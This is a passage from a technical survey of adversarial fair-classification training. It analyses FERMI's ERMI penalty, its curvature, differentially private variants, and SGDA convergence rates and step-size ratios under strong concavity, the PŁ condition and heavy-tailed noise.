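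The PŁ condition allows the adversary to have many separate best replies. The results that Yang and colleagues cite for very wide networks typically rely on the network having enough weights to fit every training example. If nearly every person has a slightly different score, an adversary that wide can memorise who belongs to which group, so its lowest training loss is zero for almost any classifier, fair or unfair. The penalty in Φ is then the same for almost every w and does not favour fair classifiers. If people from different groups share a score, an exact fit is impossible and the results no longer apply. A small network avoids memorisation, but there is no general proof that it satisfies the PŁ condition.

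### Lagrange multipliers

In the game of Agarwal and colleagues, f is linear in the second player's Lagrange multipliers, so it is concave in them but not strongly concave.

The objective does not satisfy the PŁ condition in the multiplier either. With one multiplier between 0 and B and a constraint violation g > 0, the squared gradient is g². When the multiplier is zero, the objective is gB below its maximum. The ratio of these, g/B, goes to zero as the classifier approaches the constraint limit, so no single positive PŁ constant works. For a neural classifier trained by SGDA, the general guarantee is therefore the slower ε⁻⁸ complexity.

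A ridge does work here, but it weakens the penalty on small violations. With (μ₀/2) times the squared multiplier subtracted, the adversary's best multiplier is g/μ₀ as long as this is below B, and the penalty becomes g²/(2μ₀), which is close to zero when g is small. If each unit of violation lowers the prediction loss by b, the classifier settles at a violation of b·μ₀ instead of zero.

### FERMI

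Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, chose the measure of dependence so that the second player's problem would be easy. Their method, FERMI, penalises the exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI) between prediction and group. Write p(j,z) for the share of people with prediction j in group z, and p(j) and p(z) for the overall shares. Then

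ERMI = Σ_j Σ_z p(j,z)²/(p(j)·p(z)) − 1.

This is the chi-square divergence between the actual shares and those that independence would give. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when prediction and group are independent. For the 30%/10% lender with two groups of equal size, the calculation has four terms:

| Decision and group | p(j,z) | p(j)·p(z) | p(j,z)²/(p(j)·p(z)) | Best u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
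| approved, group 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 1.06 |
| approved, group 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.35 |
| refused, group 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.306 | 0.62 |
| refused, group 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.506 | 0.80 |

The terms add up to 1.0625, so ERMI is 0.0625. Lowy and colleagues prove that mutual information never exceeds ERMI, and here it is 0.032 nats. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no decision, the gap in approval rates is at most √ERMI. In this example the bound is 0.25 and the true gap is 0.2.

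They also state that ERMI is an upper bound on the Rényi correlation, the largest correlation between any function of the prediction and any function of the group. This is wrong, because in the example that correlation is 0.25, which is larger than the ERMI. ERMI bounds the square of the correlation, so an ERMI of 0.01 guarantees only that the correlation is at most 0.1.

### ERMI as a maximum

ERMI has p(j) in a denominator, which makes it awkward to estimate from a minibatch. A batch of one person always gives an ERMI of zero, however unfair the classifier is. A batch with one person from each group gives 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. For the 30%/10% lender, the two-person estimate averages 0.34, more than five times the true value.

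Lowy and colleagues remove the denominator by introducing a matrix u with one row per group and one column per prediction. Let

Ψ(w,u) = Σ_j Σ_z [−p(j)·u_zj² + 2·u_zj·p(j,z)/√p(z)] − 1.

Each entry of u appears in only one bracket, so the entries can be maximised separately. The derivative of a bracket is −2p(j)·u_zj + 2p(j,z)/√p(z), which is zero at

u_zj = p(j,z)/(p(j)·√p(z)).

At this value the bracket equals p(j,z)²/(p(j)·p(z)), which is one term of ERMI. Adding the terms and subtracting 1 gives

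max over u of Ψ(w,u) = ERMI.

The penalised problem, L_P(w) plus λ times ERMI, is therefore the game

min over w, max over u of L_P(w) + λ·Ψ(w,u),

where λ is FERMI's fairness weight and plays the role of α.

The second player in FERMI is still an adversary that guesses a person's group from the classifier's prediction. The best value of its entry u_zj is the share of group z among people with prediction j, divided by √p(z). If g_zj = √p(z)·u_zj is its guess at that share, Ψ equals the number of groups minus 1, minus an average squared error of the guesses in which group z has weight 1/p(z). FERMI thus replaces the adversary's log loss with a squared error and its neural network with a table of guesses.

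### The curvature of FERMI's adversary

The second derivative of λΨ in the entry u_zj is −2λ·p(j), and all the mixed derivatives are zero. The curvature is weakest for the rarest prediction, so

μ = 2λ·min over j of p(j).

This agrees with the paper's Lemma 11. The 30%/10% lender approves 20% of applicants, so approval is the rarer decision and μ = 0.4λ. If it approved only 1%, μ would fall to 0.02λ.

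The table compares this with a logistic adversary that takes the decision or score plus a constant as input. The logistic values are for u = 0, where the logistic adversary's curvature is largest, and both fairness weights are 1.

| Classifier | Logistic adversary | FERMI |
|---|---|---|
| yes-or-no decisions, 20% approved | 0.038 | 0.4 |
| yes-or-no decisions, 1% approved | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| half the scores 0.19, half 0.21 | 0.000024 | 0.4 |
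| every score 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Both adversaries suffer when approvals are rare. Only the logistic adversary suffers when scores are nearly constant.

This is because FERMI treats a score of 0.2 as a 20% chance of approval, and Ŷ is the resulting random decision. With two possible predictions, ERMI therefore depends on the classifier only through the two groups' average scores. In the earlier example of a classifier that defeats a linear adversary, both groups average 0.5, so ERMI is zero. That is correct if the lender draws its decisions at random, but a cut-off of 0.7 would still treat the two groups very differently. FERMI gains its curvature partly by using an adversary too simple to detect this difference.

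For equalized odds, the adversary needs a separate matrix for each true label, and μ depends on the rarest combination of label and prediction. In the Adult test set, the unconstrained classifier of Zhang and colleagues predicts a high income for 19.7% of people, but only 5.0% of people have a low income and are predicted to have a high one. With that classifier, the adversary's objective would have about a quarter as much curvature for equalized odds as for demographic parity.

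### The algorithm

Ψ is an average over people. Let F_j(x) be the classifier's probability of prediction j for a person with features x. The contribution of one person in group z′ is

−Σ_z Σ_j F_j(x)·u_zj² + 2·Σ_j F_j(x)·u_z′j/√p(z′) − 1.

The group shares p(z) do not depend on w, so the program computes them once from the full dataset. This makes the minibatch gradients of the game correct on average at any batch size.

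FERMI starts with u = 0 and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of M people and compute F_j(x) for each of them.
2. Move w by −η_w times the average gradient of the prediction loss plus λ times the average gradient of the people's contributions to Ψ.
3. Move each entry u_zj by 2λη_u times the batch average of F_j(x)·(t − u_zj), where t is 1/√p(z) for people in group z and 0 for everyone else.
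4. If u has left a ball of fixed radius around zero, move it back to the nearest point of the ball.

At the end the algorithm returns the w from a randomly chosen step.

Step 3 keeps a running estimate of the group shares for each prediction. Each entry's update is proportional to F_j(x), so the estimates change slowly in the column for a rare prediction, where the objective has weak curvature.

Step 4 is needed for the proof because f is smooth and its gradients have bounded variance only if u is bounded. Lowy and colleagues omit the step in their experiments without ill effect. This works because, if 2λη_u is at most 1, step 3 moves each entry of u to a weighted average of its old value and numbers between 0 and 1/√p(z), so an entry that starts at zero stays in that range.

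Lowy and colleagues say that earlier stochastic methods, including that of Zhang and colleagues, lack convergence guarantees because their gradients are biased, which is true of the projected update but not of plain adversarial debiasing. Without the projection, the method minimises L_P − α·L_A, which is also an average over people, so its minibatch gradients are unbiased with any adversary, but it lacks strong concavity.

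### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 of Lowy and colleagues has three assumptions:

- The prediction loss and the probabilities F_j are smooth in w and have bounded slopes.
- Every group appears in the data.
- Every prediction has at least some fixed positive share at every step of training.

For any batch size, FERMI reaches an ε-stationary point of L_P + λ·ERMI with O(ε⁻⁵) single-sample gradients. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by 100,000. With batches of order ε⁻², the bound improves to O(ε⁻⁴).

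The formal version of the theorem covers only large batches. For a batch size of 1, Lowy and colleagues rely on Lin and colleagues' remark that their proof extends to small batches, with a bound of order κ³ε⁻⁵.

The dependence on κ matters when one prediction is rare. Since f curves by at least 2λ times the share of the most common prediction, κ is at least 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the 30%/10% lender and at least 99 for one that approves 1%. Between these two lenders μ drops twentyfold, which multiplies the bound by 8,000 if ℓ stays the same. The theorem also sets the step-size ratio ρ in proportion to κ², so the classifier would have to move 400 times more slowly relative to the adversary. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) shows that this scaling is needed under the PŁ condition, where no ratio of smaller order than κ² guarantees convergence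 in every game.

The assumption about prediction shares depends on the path of training, which nobody controls in advance. Lowy and colleagues argue that it holds if w stays in a bounded region and the classifier outputs probabilities through a softmax, the many-label version of σ. They are right, but the guaranteed share can be tiny. For a yes-or-no classifier with logits between −5 and 5, it is 0.7%. If the classifier moves towards refusing everyone, μ approaches zero.

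Without this assumption, the game is only concave in the adversary's parameters, and the bound rises to O(ε⁻⁸). Lowy and colleagues suggest adding a small ridge penalty to recover ε⁻⁵. As with the logistic adversary, that rate holds for a penalty of fixed size, and κ grows as the penalty shrinks.

Theorem 2 extends the result from the training data to the population the data come from. It covers a variant that uses each record only once, so the number of records limits the number of steps. With every constant set to 1, ε = 0.1 would require 100,000 records, about three times the size of the Adult training set. The theorem guarantees that some dataset size is large enough but doesn't specify that size, because the proof relies on the estimated group shares converging to the true ones at an unspecified speed.

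### Later single-sample bounds

Later analyses improve on ε⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues proved a bound of order κ⁴ε⁻⁴ with single samples for alternating SGDA, in which the adversary is updated using the classifier's new weights instead of its old ones. Their proof needs only the PŁ condition, which FERMI's adversary satisfies whenever it is strongly concave. Ignoring constants, the new bound is lower than κ³ε⁻⁵ only if κ is below 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, it is 25 times lower for a lender with κ = 4 but only 1% lower for one with κ = 99.

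A smoothed version of the algorithm, which also penalises the classifier for moving far from a running average of its past weights, has a bound of order κ²ε⁻⁴ when ε is small, which is better for every κ. Yang and colleagues also list a bound of κ³ε⁻⁴ for an earlier method, ALSET, which needs extra assumptions about how fast the second derivatives of f change.

These theorems assume that f is smooth for all u, but FERMI's objective is smooth only for bounded u. Since the entries of u stay between 0 and 1/√p(z) without any projection, the proofs should still apply, though neither paper includes this argument.

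### A private version

Fair training requires the protected attribute of each person in the data, and privacy law may restrict its use. Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, adapted FERMI to satisfy differential privacy. Here, differential privacy means that changing one person's recorded Z hardly changes the distribution of the trained classifier. If two datasets differ only in one person's Z, the probability of any set of results under one is at most e^τ times its probability under the other, plus a small δ. A smaller τ gives more privacy.

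The algorithm is FERMI with Gaussian noise added to both players' updates. The classifier's step needs noise only in the fairness term, because the prediction loss does not use Z. The noise variance grows with the number of training steps, falls with the square of the number of records N, and is larger if one group is very small. The protection extends to all of a person's data if the variance in the adversary's step is at least doubled and the classifier's step also gets more noise.

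More training no longer drives the gradient to zero, because every extra step requires more noise in all of them. The convergence theorem instead bounds the expected squared gradient norm by a constant times

√(d·ln(1/δ))/(τ·N),

where d is the number of classifier weights or the number of entries in u, whichever is larger. With 122 weights, the 32,561 training records of Adult, τ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a constant of 1, the gradient norm is about 0.03. With a million weights it is about 0.32.

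This was the first convergence proof for a differentially private algorithm in nonconvex-strongly-concave games. It does not improve FERMI's rate, and it has the same weakness. The paper describes the adversary's problem as strongly concave for every w, but the curvature is still 2λ times the share of the rarest prediction, and a softmax keeps that share positive but lets it get arbitrarily close to zero.

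## How the convergence rate is derived

Lin and colleagues analyse SGDA as gradient descent on Φ with a slightly inaccurate gradient. The exact gradient, ∇Φ(w), is the slope of the objective against the best possible adversary, but SGDA uses the slope against the current adversary. The proof bounds the gap between the current adversary and the best one, and shows that this gap stays small if the classifier changes slowly enough.

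### The algorithm

SGDA starts from weights w₀ and u₀ and repeats the same step T times. At step t it draws M independent samples, computes the average gradients ĝ_w and ĝ_u of f at the point (w_t, u_t), and sets

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_w·ĝ_w,

u_{t+1} = P(u_t + η_u·ĝ_u),

where P moves a point to the nearest point of U, the set of allowed adversary weights. Both updates use the old weights. At the end the algorithm picks one of w₀, …, w_{T−1} at random, each with the same probability, and returns it.

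The step sizes are

η_u = 1/ℓ and η_w = 1/(16κ²ℓ),

so the step-size ratio ρ is 16κ². This difference in speed is why the literature calls the method "two-time-scale". Lin and colleagues use 1/(16(κ+1)²ℓ) for the classifier, which is almost the same when κ is large. The version here gives simpler constants.

Three quantities appear throughout the proof. The adversary's error is δ_t = ‖u_t − u*(w_t)‖², the squared distance between its weights and its best reply to the current classifier. Δ is Φ(w₀) minus the minimum of Φ. D is the diameter of U, so δ₀ is at most D².

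### The classifier's progress

Suppose for now that the gradients are exact, and write g_t for ∇_w f(w_t, u_t). The structural lemma in the section on smoothness says that Φ is smooth with constant (1 + κ)ℓ, so

Φ(w_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(w_t) − η_w·∇Φ(w_t)·g_t + ½(1 + κ)ℓ·η_w²·‖g_t‖².

For any two vectors, −a·b = −½‖a‖² − ½‖b‖² + ½‖a − b‖². Applying this to ∇Φ(w_t) and g_t gives

Φ(w_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(w_t) − (η_w/2)‖∇Φ(w_t)‖² + (η_w/2)‖∇Φ(w_t) − g_t‖² − (η_w/2)(1 − (1 + κ)ℓη_w)‖g_t‖².

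The last term is never positive, because η_w is below 1/((1 + κ)ℓ), so it can go. The lemma also says that ∇Φ(w_t) is ∇_w f at the best reply u*(w_t). By smoothness, the gradient error ‖∇Φ(w_t) − g_t‖ is then at most ℓ times the distance from u_t to u*(w_t). The result is the descent inequality:

Φ(w_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(w_t) − (η_w/2)‖∇Φ(w_t)‖² + (η_w/2)ℓ²δ_t.

Φ is sure to decrease whenever ‖∇Φ(w_t)‖² is larger than ℓ²δ_t. Otherwise, the classifier's update may be based on an out-of-date adversary, and the step can increase Φ.

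### The adversary's lag

During one step the adversary moves towards its best reply, and then the best reply moves because the classifier has changed.

For the adversary's own move, hold w_t fixed. Let d = u_t − u*(w_t), and let q be the difference between the adversary's gradients at u_t and at u*(w_t). An ascent step that starts at the best reply ends at the best reply once P has been applied, and P never increases the distance between two points. Therefore

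‖u_{t+1} − u*(w_t)‖² ≤ ‖d + q/ℓ‖² = ‖d‖² + (2/ℓ)·d·q + ‖q‖²/ℓ².

Every concave function with smoothness constant ℓ satisfies ‖q‖² ≤ −ℓ·d·q, which reduces the right-hand side to ‖d‖² + (1/ℓ)·d·q. Strong concavity gives d·q ≤ −μ‖d‖². Hence

‖u_{t+1} − u*(w_t)‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)·δ_t.

Next, the target moves. For any c > 0, ‖a + b‖² ≤ (1 + c)‖a‖² + (1 + 1/c)‖b‖². Let a be the error that remains after the ascent step and b the shift in the best reply, and choose c = 1/(2κ). The factor on the old error is then (1 + 1/(2κ))(1 − 1/κ), which is less than 1 − 1/(2κ), and the factor on the shift is 1 + 2κ, which is at most 3κ. Since the best reply moves at most κ times as far as w,

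δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ))·δ_t + 3κ³η_w²‖g_t‖².

Finally, ‖g_t‖² is at most 2‖∇Φ(w_t)‖² + 2ℓ²δ_t, which gives the tracking inequality:

δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + 6κ³ℓ²η_w²)·δ_t + 6κ³η_w²‖∇Φ(w_t)‖².

With the chosen η_w, the term 6κ³ℓ²η_w² is 6/(256κ), so the whole factor on δ_t is below 1 − 1/(4κ).

### Adding up the steps

Let S be the sum of ‖∇Φ(w_t)‖² over all T steps. Adding the tracking inequality over the run and rearranging gives

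sum of δ_t ≤ 4κD² + 24κ⁴η_w²·S.

Adding the descent inequality over the run gives (η_w/2)·S ≤ Δ + (η_w/2)ℓ²·(sum of δ_t). Inserting the bound on the errors,

(η_w/2)·S ≤ Δ + 2η_wκℓ²D² + (η_w/2)·24κ⁴ℓ²η_w²·S.

S now stands on both sides, because large gradients make the classifier move fast, which makes the adversary lag, which makes the gradients less reliable. The argument works only if 24κ⁴ℓ²η_w² is less than 1, and this is what forces η_w to be of order 1/(κ²ℓ). For η_w = 1/(16κ²ℓ) it is 3/32. Moving that term to the left and dividing by T gives

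S/T ≤ (36κ²ℓΔ + 5κℓ²D²)/T.

The average squared gradient is therefore at most ε² after

T = (36κ²ℓΔ + 5κℓ²D²)/ε²

steps, which is O(κ²ε⁻²) when Δ, ℓ and D are fixed.

The D² term comes from starting with a bad adversary. Yang and colleagues, whose bound has a similar term, suggest training the adversary alone first. With exact gradients, the adversary's error shrinks exponentially during this phase.

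### Where κ² comes from

A rough calculation gives the same step size without the inequalities. When the classifier moves by η_w‖∇Φ‖, the adversary's best reply moves by up to κ times as much. The adversary closes about 1/κ of the remaining distance per step in the flattest direction of its problem, so it stays about κ²η_w‖∇Φ‖ from its best reply. This makes the classifier's gradient wrong by about ℓ times that distance, or κ²ℓη_w‖∇Φ‖. The error is smaller than the gradient only if η_w is below about 1/(κ²ℓ).

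One of the two factors of κ would remain even with a perfect adversary, because exact gradient descent on Φ, whose smoothness constant is (1 + κ)ℓ, needs up to 2(1 + κ)ℓΔ/ε² steps. The other factor arises because the adversary takes only one step at a time. Retraining the adversary almost to its optimum before each classifier step would not remove this factor, because each retraining takes on the order of κ·log(1/ε) steps.

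The small game from the section on smoothness, f(w,u) = w·u − (μ/2)·u² with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, shows what happens when the classifier learns too fast. With μ = 0.1, ℓ is about 1.05 and κ is about 10.5. If both step sizes are 1/ℓ, a run that starts at w = 0.1 and u = 0 spirals outwards. The adversary's weight u soon reaches its limits, and w keeps swinging more than 1.8 to either side of the minimum at zero.

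Near w = 0, this game converges exactly when η_w < μ = 0.1. At η_w = 0.05, the two players' parameters spiral toward the solution, and the spiral shrinks by about 2.4% per step. The proof requires a step of 0.0005, nearly 200 times smaller than the limit, because its guarantee must cover every game with the same ℓ and μ. Some games need a step-size ratio of order κ², at least under the PŁ condition, so the small step is not only due to a weakness in the proof.

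In practice, developers tune the ratio instead of computing κ. Lin and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist small changes to their inputs, with step sizes of 0.001 for the maximising player and 0.00005 for the classifier. That ratio is 20, but their theorem requires at least 64 even in the easiest case, κ = 1. This version still beat a method with equal step sizes and 20 ascent steps per descent step on all three datasets.

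### Adding noise

With minibatches, each average gradient has a random error of variance at most σ²/M, which changes both inequalities.

In the descent inequality, the noise in the classifier's step adds at most κℓη_w²σ²/M. In the tracking inequality, the adversary's own noise adds 1.5σ²/(ℓ²M) per step. The classifier's noise also moves the adversary's best reply, which adds 3κ³η_w²σ²/M, or about 0.012σ²/(κℓ²M). Together, these two terms add less than 2σ²/(ℓ²M) per step to the adversary's error.

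The adversary forgets old errors slowly, at a rate of 1/(4κ) per step in the bound, so the additions pile up to an average of

8κσ²/(ℓ²M).

This floor is real, not just a product of loose inequalities. Suppose the adversary has a single weight and curvature μ. Each step multiplies its error by 1 − 1/κ and adds a random kick with variance σ²/(ℓ²M). The error's variance then settles at about κσ²/(2ℓ²M).

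Repeating the summation with the new terms gives

average of E‖∇Φ(w_t)‖² ≤ (36κ²ℓΔ + 5κℓ²D²)/T + 9κσ²/M.

More steps shrink the first term but not the second. With these step sizes and a fixed batch size, the guarantee never improves beyond 9κσ²/M, however long training continues. To get below ε², a developer can make each term equal to ε²/2, which requires

M = 18κσ²/ε² and T = (72κ²ℓΔ + 10κℓ²D²)/ε².

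The number of single-sample gradients is M·T, or O(κ³ε⁻⁴). The original proof by Lin and colleagues uses M = 26κσ²/ε², and their 2025 version uses M = 48κσ²/ε². If 18κσ²/ε² is less than 1, one sample per step is enough and the bound is the same as for exact gradients.

The 2020 proof sets c = 1/(2(κ − 1)) in the tracking step but omits the resulting factor (2κ − 1)/(2κ − 2) on the adversary's noise. This factor grows without limit as κ approaches 1. Setting c = 1/(2κ), as here, fixes the problem but makes the constant slightly larger.

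The third factor of κ comes almost entirely from the adversary's noise, which contributes 8κσ²/M to the average squared gradient before the final rounding. The noise in the classifier's descent step contributes σ²/(8κM), which is 64κ² times smaller. The classifier's steps are so small that noise largely cancels over many of them. The adversary takes the largest step that smoothness allows, and every error in its weights directly affects the classifier's gradient. If only one player can use large batches, it should therefore be the adversary.

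If κ = 4 (the smallest value possible for FERMI with the 30%/10% lender), ε = 0.1, and every other constant is 1, the bound gives 119,200 steps with batches of 7,200 people. This amounts to 858 million single-sample gradients, or about 26,000 passes over Adult's training records, compared with 50 passes in AIF360's default run.

A batch that contains all N training records gives the exact gradient of the training objective, so the batch size M never has to exceed N. In this example, the required batch of 1,800κ exceeds the 32,561 records of Adult once κ passes about 18. For larger κ, training on the full dataset at every step takes less computation than the minibatch bound, growing as N·κ²ε⁻² instead of κ³ε⁻⁴.

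### Noise without a finite variance

The calculation relies on σ² being finite. *The Role of Gradient Modification in Heavy-Tailed Nonconvex Stochastic Min-Max Optimization* (Zhu, Xu and Ji, 2026) assumes only that the p-th power of the error averages at most σ^p, for some p between 1 and 2. This weaker assumption covers noise in which rare, enormous errors make the variance infinite.

Many researchers expected plain SGDA to fail in this case, so they limited the size of each gradient (clipping) or rescaled it to a fixed length. They expected failure because, after one step using a noisy gradient with infinite variance, the expected squared gradient at the next point is also infinite, even for the function w²/2. However, the p-th power of the gradient's norm can still have a finite average.

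Zhu and colleagues prove that unmodified SGDA converges with large enough batches. It uses on the order of κ^{3p/(2(p−1))}·ε^{−2p/(p−1)} single-sample gradients. This is κ³ε⁻⁴ at p = 2, which they call the best known result for SGDA under bounded variance, and κ^{4.5}ε⁻⁶ at p = 1.5.

All of the extra computation comes from the batch size, which grows from κε⁻² to κ^{2.5}ε⁻⁴, while the number of steps stays at κ²ε⁻². When training on a fixed dataset, the variance is always finite, but a few extreme records can make σ² so large that the usual bound is of little use.

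### One sample per step

Batches of thousands are unusual in practice, and M is often 128 or less. With M = 1 and η_u = 1/ℓ, the bound cannot fall below 9κσ², so the adversary's step size has to shrink instead. Up to constants, the requirements are as follows.

- With step size η_u, the adversary loses a fraction μη_u of its error per step and gains η_u²σ², so δ settles near η_uσ²/μ. The squared error in the classifier's gradient is ℓ² times this, or κℓη_uσ². Keeping it below ε² requires η_u of order ε²/(κℓσ²).
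- The lag calculation again requires η_w to be at most η_u/κ², which is ε²/(κ³ℓσ²).

The number of steps is of order Δ/(η_wε²), which is κ³ℓσ²Δ/ε⁴. Without the noise in the classifier's step, using one sample per step would therefore take no more samples in total than using large batches. That noise moves w at random, which shifts the adversary's target u*(w). Published analyses differ in how they handle these shifts.

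The tracking inequality treats noise as drift, bounding every shift of the adversary's best reply as if it pointed in the worst direction. The noise in one classifier step moves the best reply by about κη_wσ. If all these shifts pointed the same way, the adversary would trail its best reply by κη_wσ/(μη_u), and the classifier's gradient would be wrong by κ²(η_w/η_u)σ.

Keeping this error below ε requires η_w ≤ εη_u/(κ²σ), which is ε/σ times its earlier value. The number of steps rises to order κ³ℓσ³Δ/ε⁵. This matches the O(κ³ε⁻⁵) in Lin and colleagues' remark on small batches, which has no written proof. Large batches avoid the problem because they reduce the noise from σ to about ε/√κ.

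Independent random shifts partly cancel, so n shifts of a fixed size move the target by about √n times that size, rather than n times. *Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems* (Chen, Sun and Yin, 2021) uses this cancellation by showing that the target u*(w) is a smooth function of w. Each shift is then a linear function of the classifier's step plus a remainder that is quadratic in the step. The noise in the linear part averages to zero, so it does not build up into a drift. Only the remainder does, and it is small because it scales with η_w², which is much smaller than η_w.

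The small game shows why the smoothness of the best reply matters. With μ = 0.1, the best reply is 10w until w reaches 0.1, and 1 after that. If w is at 0.1 and moves by +s or −s with equal probability, the best reply stays at 1 in the first case and falls to 1 − 10s in the second. It therefore shifts by −5s on average, although the average change in w is zero. If the best reply curved smoothly, its average shift would be of order s².

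This requires additional assumptions, including that the second derivatives of f do not change abruptly (a Lipschitz Hessian). That condition excludes networks with ELU units, which Lin and colleagues used in their image experiments. The slope of an ELU unit is continuous, but its curvature jumps at zero.

Chen and colleagues also assume that f is Lipschitz in both players' weights together, meaning that its slopes are bounded. This is impossible if the adversary's weights are unlimited, because the slope of a strongly concave function grows without bound away from its peak. The min-max part of the argument appears to need bounded slopes only in w, which is how Yang and colleagues describe the assumption.

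Their algorithm for min-max problems takes of order κ ascent steps for each descent step, with one sample for each step. After K descent steps, the average squared gradient of Φ is of order

κ²/K + κ/√K.

For small ε, the second term determines the number of descent steps, and reducing it to ε² takes K = κ²ε⁻⁴ of them. Each descent step comes with about κ ascent steps, so the total is O(κ³ε⁻⁴). Chen and colleagues write this as κ³ε⁻² because their ε bounds the squared gradient norm.

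**Tracking the value gap.** Yang and colleagues measure the adversary's error by the value gap Φ(w) − f(w,u) rather than by the distance to the best reply, because under the PŁ condition there may be many best replies, so a smooth function u*(w) may not exist. They show that Φ plus a constant times this gap decreases on average, apart from noise.

Bounding the effect of noise in w on the gap requires no condition on second derivatives. The gradients of Φ and f both change gradually, so zero-mean noise in w changes the expected gap only by a term of order κℓη_w²σ². Since η_w is of order η_u/κ², this term is negligible compared with the effect of the adversary's noise.

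For an ascent step with η_u ≤ 1/ℓ, smoothness and the PŁ condition together give

average new gap ≤ (1 − μη_u)·(old gap) + ½ℓη_u²σ².

The gap therefore settles near κη_uσ²/2. To bound the error in the classifier's gradient, the proof converts the gap back into a distance. The squared distance to the nearest best reply is at most 2/μ times the gap, so the squared gradient error is at most 2κℓ times the gap, which is about κ²ℓη_uσ² once the gap settles. This is κ times the figure for distance tracking.

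The adversary's step size must then be of order ε²/(κ²ℓσ²). Yang and colleagues set the classifier's step 68κ² times smaller in the noisy regime, which gives a total of O(κ⁴ε⁻⁴). Without noise, their bound is again O(κ²ε⁻²).

The table compares the three analyses for M = 1 and small ε, leaving out constants and powers of ℓ, σ and Δ. The step sizes in the first column come from the calculation for the drift case.

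| | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's problem | strongly concave | strongly concave, Lipschitz Hessian, bounded slopes | PŁ |
| Measure of the adversary's error | distance to best reply | distance to best reply | value gap |
| Noise in w | counted as drift | cancels to first order | cancels to first order |
| Adversary's step size η_u | ε²/κ | ε²/κ | ε²/κ² |
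| Classifier's step size η_w | ε³/κ³ | ε²/κ² | ε²/κ⁴ |
| Ascent steps per descent step | 1 | about κ | 1 |
| Single-sample gradients | κ³ε⁻⁵ | κ³ε⁻⁴ | κ⁴ε⁻⁴ |

Yang and colleagues proved their bound for alternating updates. Lin and colleagues update both players at once, and in 2025 they still listed the gap between ε⁻⁵ and ε⁻⁴ as open for their algorithm. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* closed this gap in 2026 by proving the bound of order κ²ε⁻² + κ⁴σ²ε⁻⁴ for simultaneous updates as well. The result also covers strongly concave adversaries.

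For FERMI, the κ³ε⁻⁴ bound of Chen and colleagues applies only if the classifier's outputs have well-behaved second derivatives. A network with sigmoid or softmax units throughout can meet this condition, at least while its weights stay bounded. Otherwise, the κ⁴ε⁻⁴ bound applies if the classifier is still smooth.

### The guarantee covers a random iterate

All these theorems bound the average expected squared gradient norm over the run. The algorithm returns w_t for a uniformly random t, so the expected squared gradient norm at the returned classifier equals that average and is at most ε². By Markov's inequality, the returned classifier has ‖∇Φ(w)‖ ≤ 2ε with probability at least 3/4.

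The proof gives no similar guarantee for the last iterate. If the gradient norm is zero for the first 99 steps and 10ε at the hundredth and last, the average squared norm is still ε². The proof also allows the classifier to reach a stationary point and then leave it. This can happen if the adversary is still far from its best reply, because the next update then follows a wrong gradient. Lin and colleagues note that the proof permits large changes in u while w is almost stationary.

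The best iterate would be a better choice than a random one, but finding it requires the best adversary for every w_t in order to compute ∇Φ(w_t). It takes less computation to run the algorithm five times with independent samples and draw one classifier at random from each run. The chance that all five have a gradient norm above 2ε is at most 1 in 1,024. A developer can then train a new adversary against each of the five and keep the classifier with the smallest gradient norm.

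Lin and colleagues observe that in practice people return the weights at which the learning curve has levelled off. The AIF360 and Fairlearn runs likewise return their final weights, so the theorem would not cover their classifiers even if every assumption about f held.

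## How the rate compares with lower bounds and other algorithms

### The step-size ratio in a small game

The convergence proof for SGDA makes the adversary 16κ² times faster than the classifier, and the number of steps it requires grows in proportion to that ratio, ρ. If a much smaller ratio also converged, training would take far fewer steps. The game

f(w,u) = −½w² + ½wu − 0.05u²

lets us compare ratios directly. The adversary's best reply is u = 5w, so Φ(w) = 0.75w², which has its minimum at w = 0. But f itself curves downwards in w, so against an adversary that stayed at u = 0, descent would carry the classifier away from zero. Only the adversary's response brings it back. Here μ = 0.1, ℓ is about 1.2 and κ about 12, so κ² is about 150.

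With exact gradients, each SGDA step multiplies the pair (w,u) by a fixed matrix. The table gives the long-run change per step in the size of the iterates, for η_u = 0.5.

| Ratio ρ | Classifier's step η_w | Change per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | +2.8% |
| 20 | 0.025 | −1.2% |
| 75 | 0.0067 | −2.2% |
| 150 | 0.0033 | −0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | −0.08% |

At ρ = 5 the iterates spiral outwards. They start to converge at ρ just below 11, and convergence is fastest near 75. Beyond that, the adversary easily tracks the classifier, and the classifier's small steps slow training.

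If f curves downwards in w with curvature a, the classifier drifts away at a rate of aη_w per step, while the adversary approaches its best response at a rate of μη_u. With small steps, and provided Φ has a proper minimum, the game converges if ρ is above a/μ, which gives the threshold of 10 here. Since a is at most ℓ, any ρ above κ is enough in a two-weight game of this form.

As *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* reports, Haochuan Li, Farzan Farnia and colleagues proved in 2022 that a step-size ratio of order κ is enough for local convergence when the adversary's problem is strongly concave. They also built a quadratic game in which simultaneous updates do not converge at any ratio up to κ.

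### Why a global guarantee can need κ²

A real training run starts far from any solution, and there a ratio of order κ may not be enough. Junsoo Ha, who wrote the 2026 paper, proves this for adversaries that satisfy only the PŁ condition. In Ha's game, the classifier has two weights, w, and the adversary has two pairs of weights, a and b:

f = √2·w·a − ‖a‖² − ½‖R(a,b)‖².

For every a, some b makes the function R zero. The best adversary picks that b, so the last term of Φ vanishes and Φ(w) = ½‖w‖², which is very easy for the classifier to minimise.

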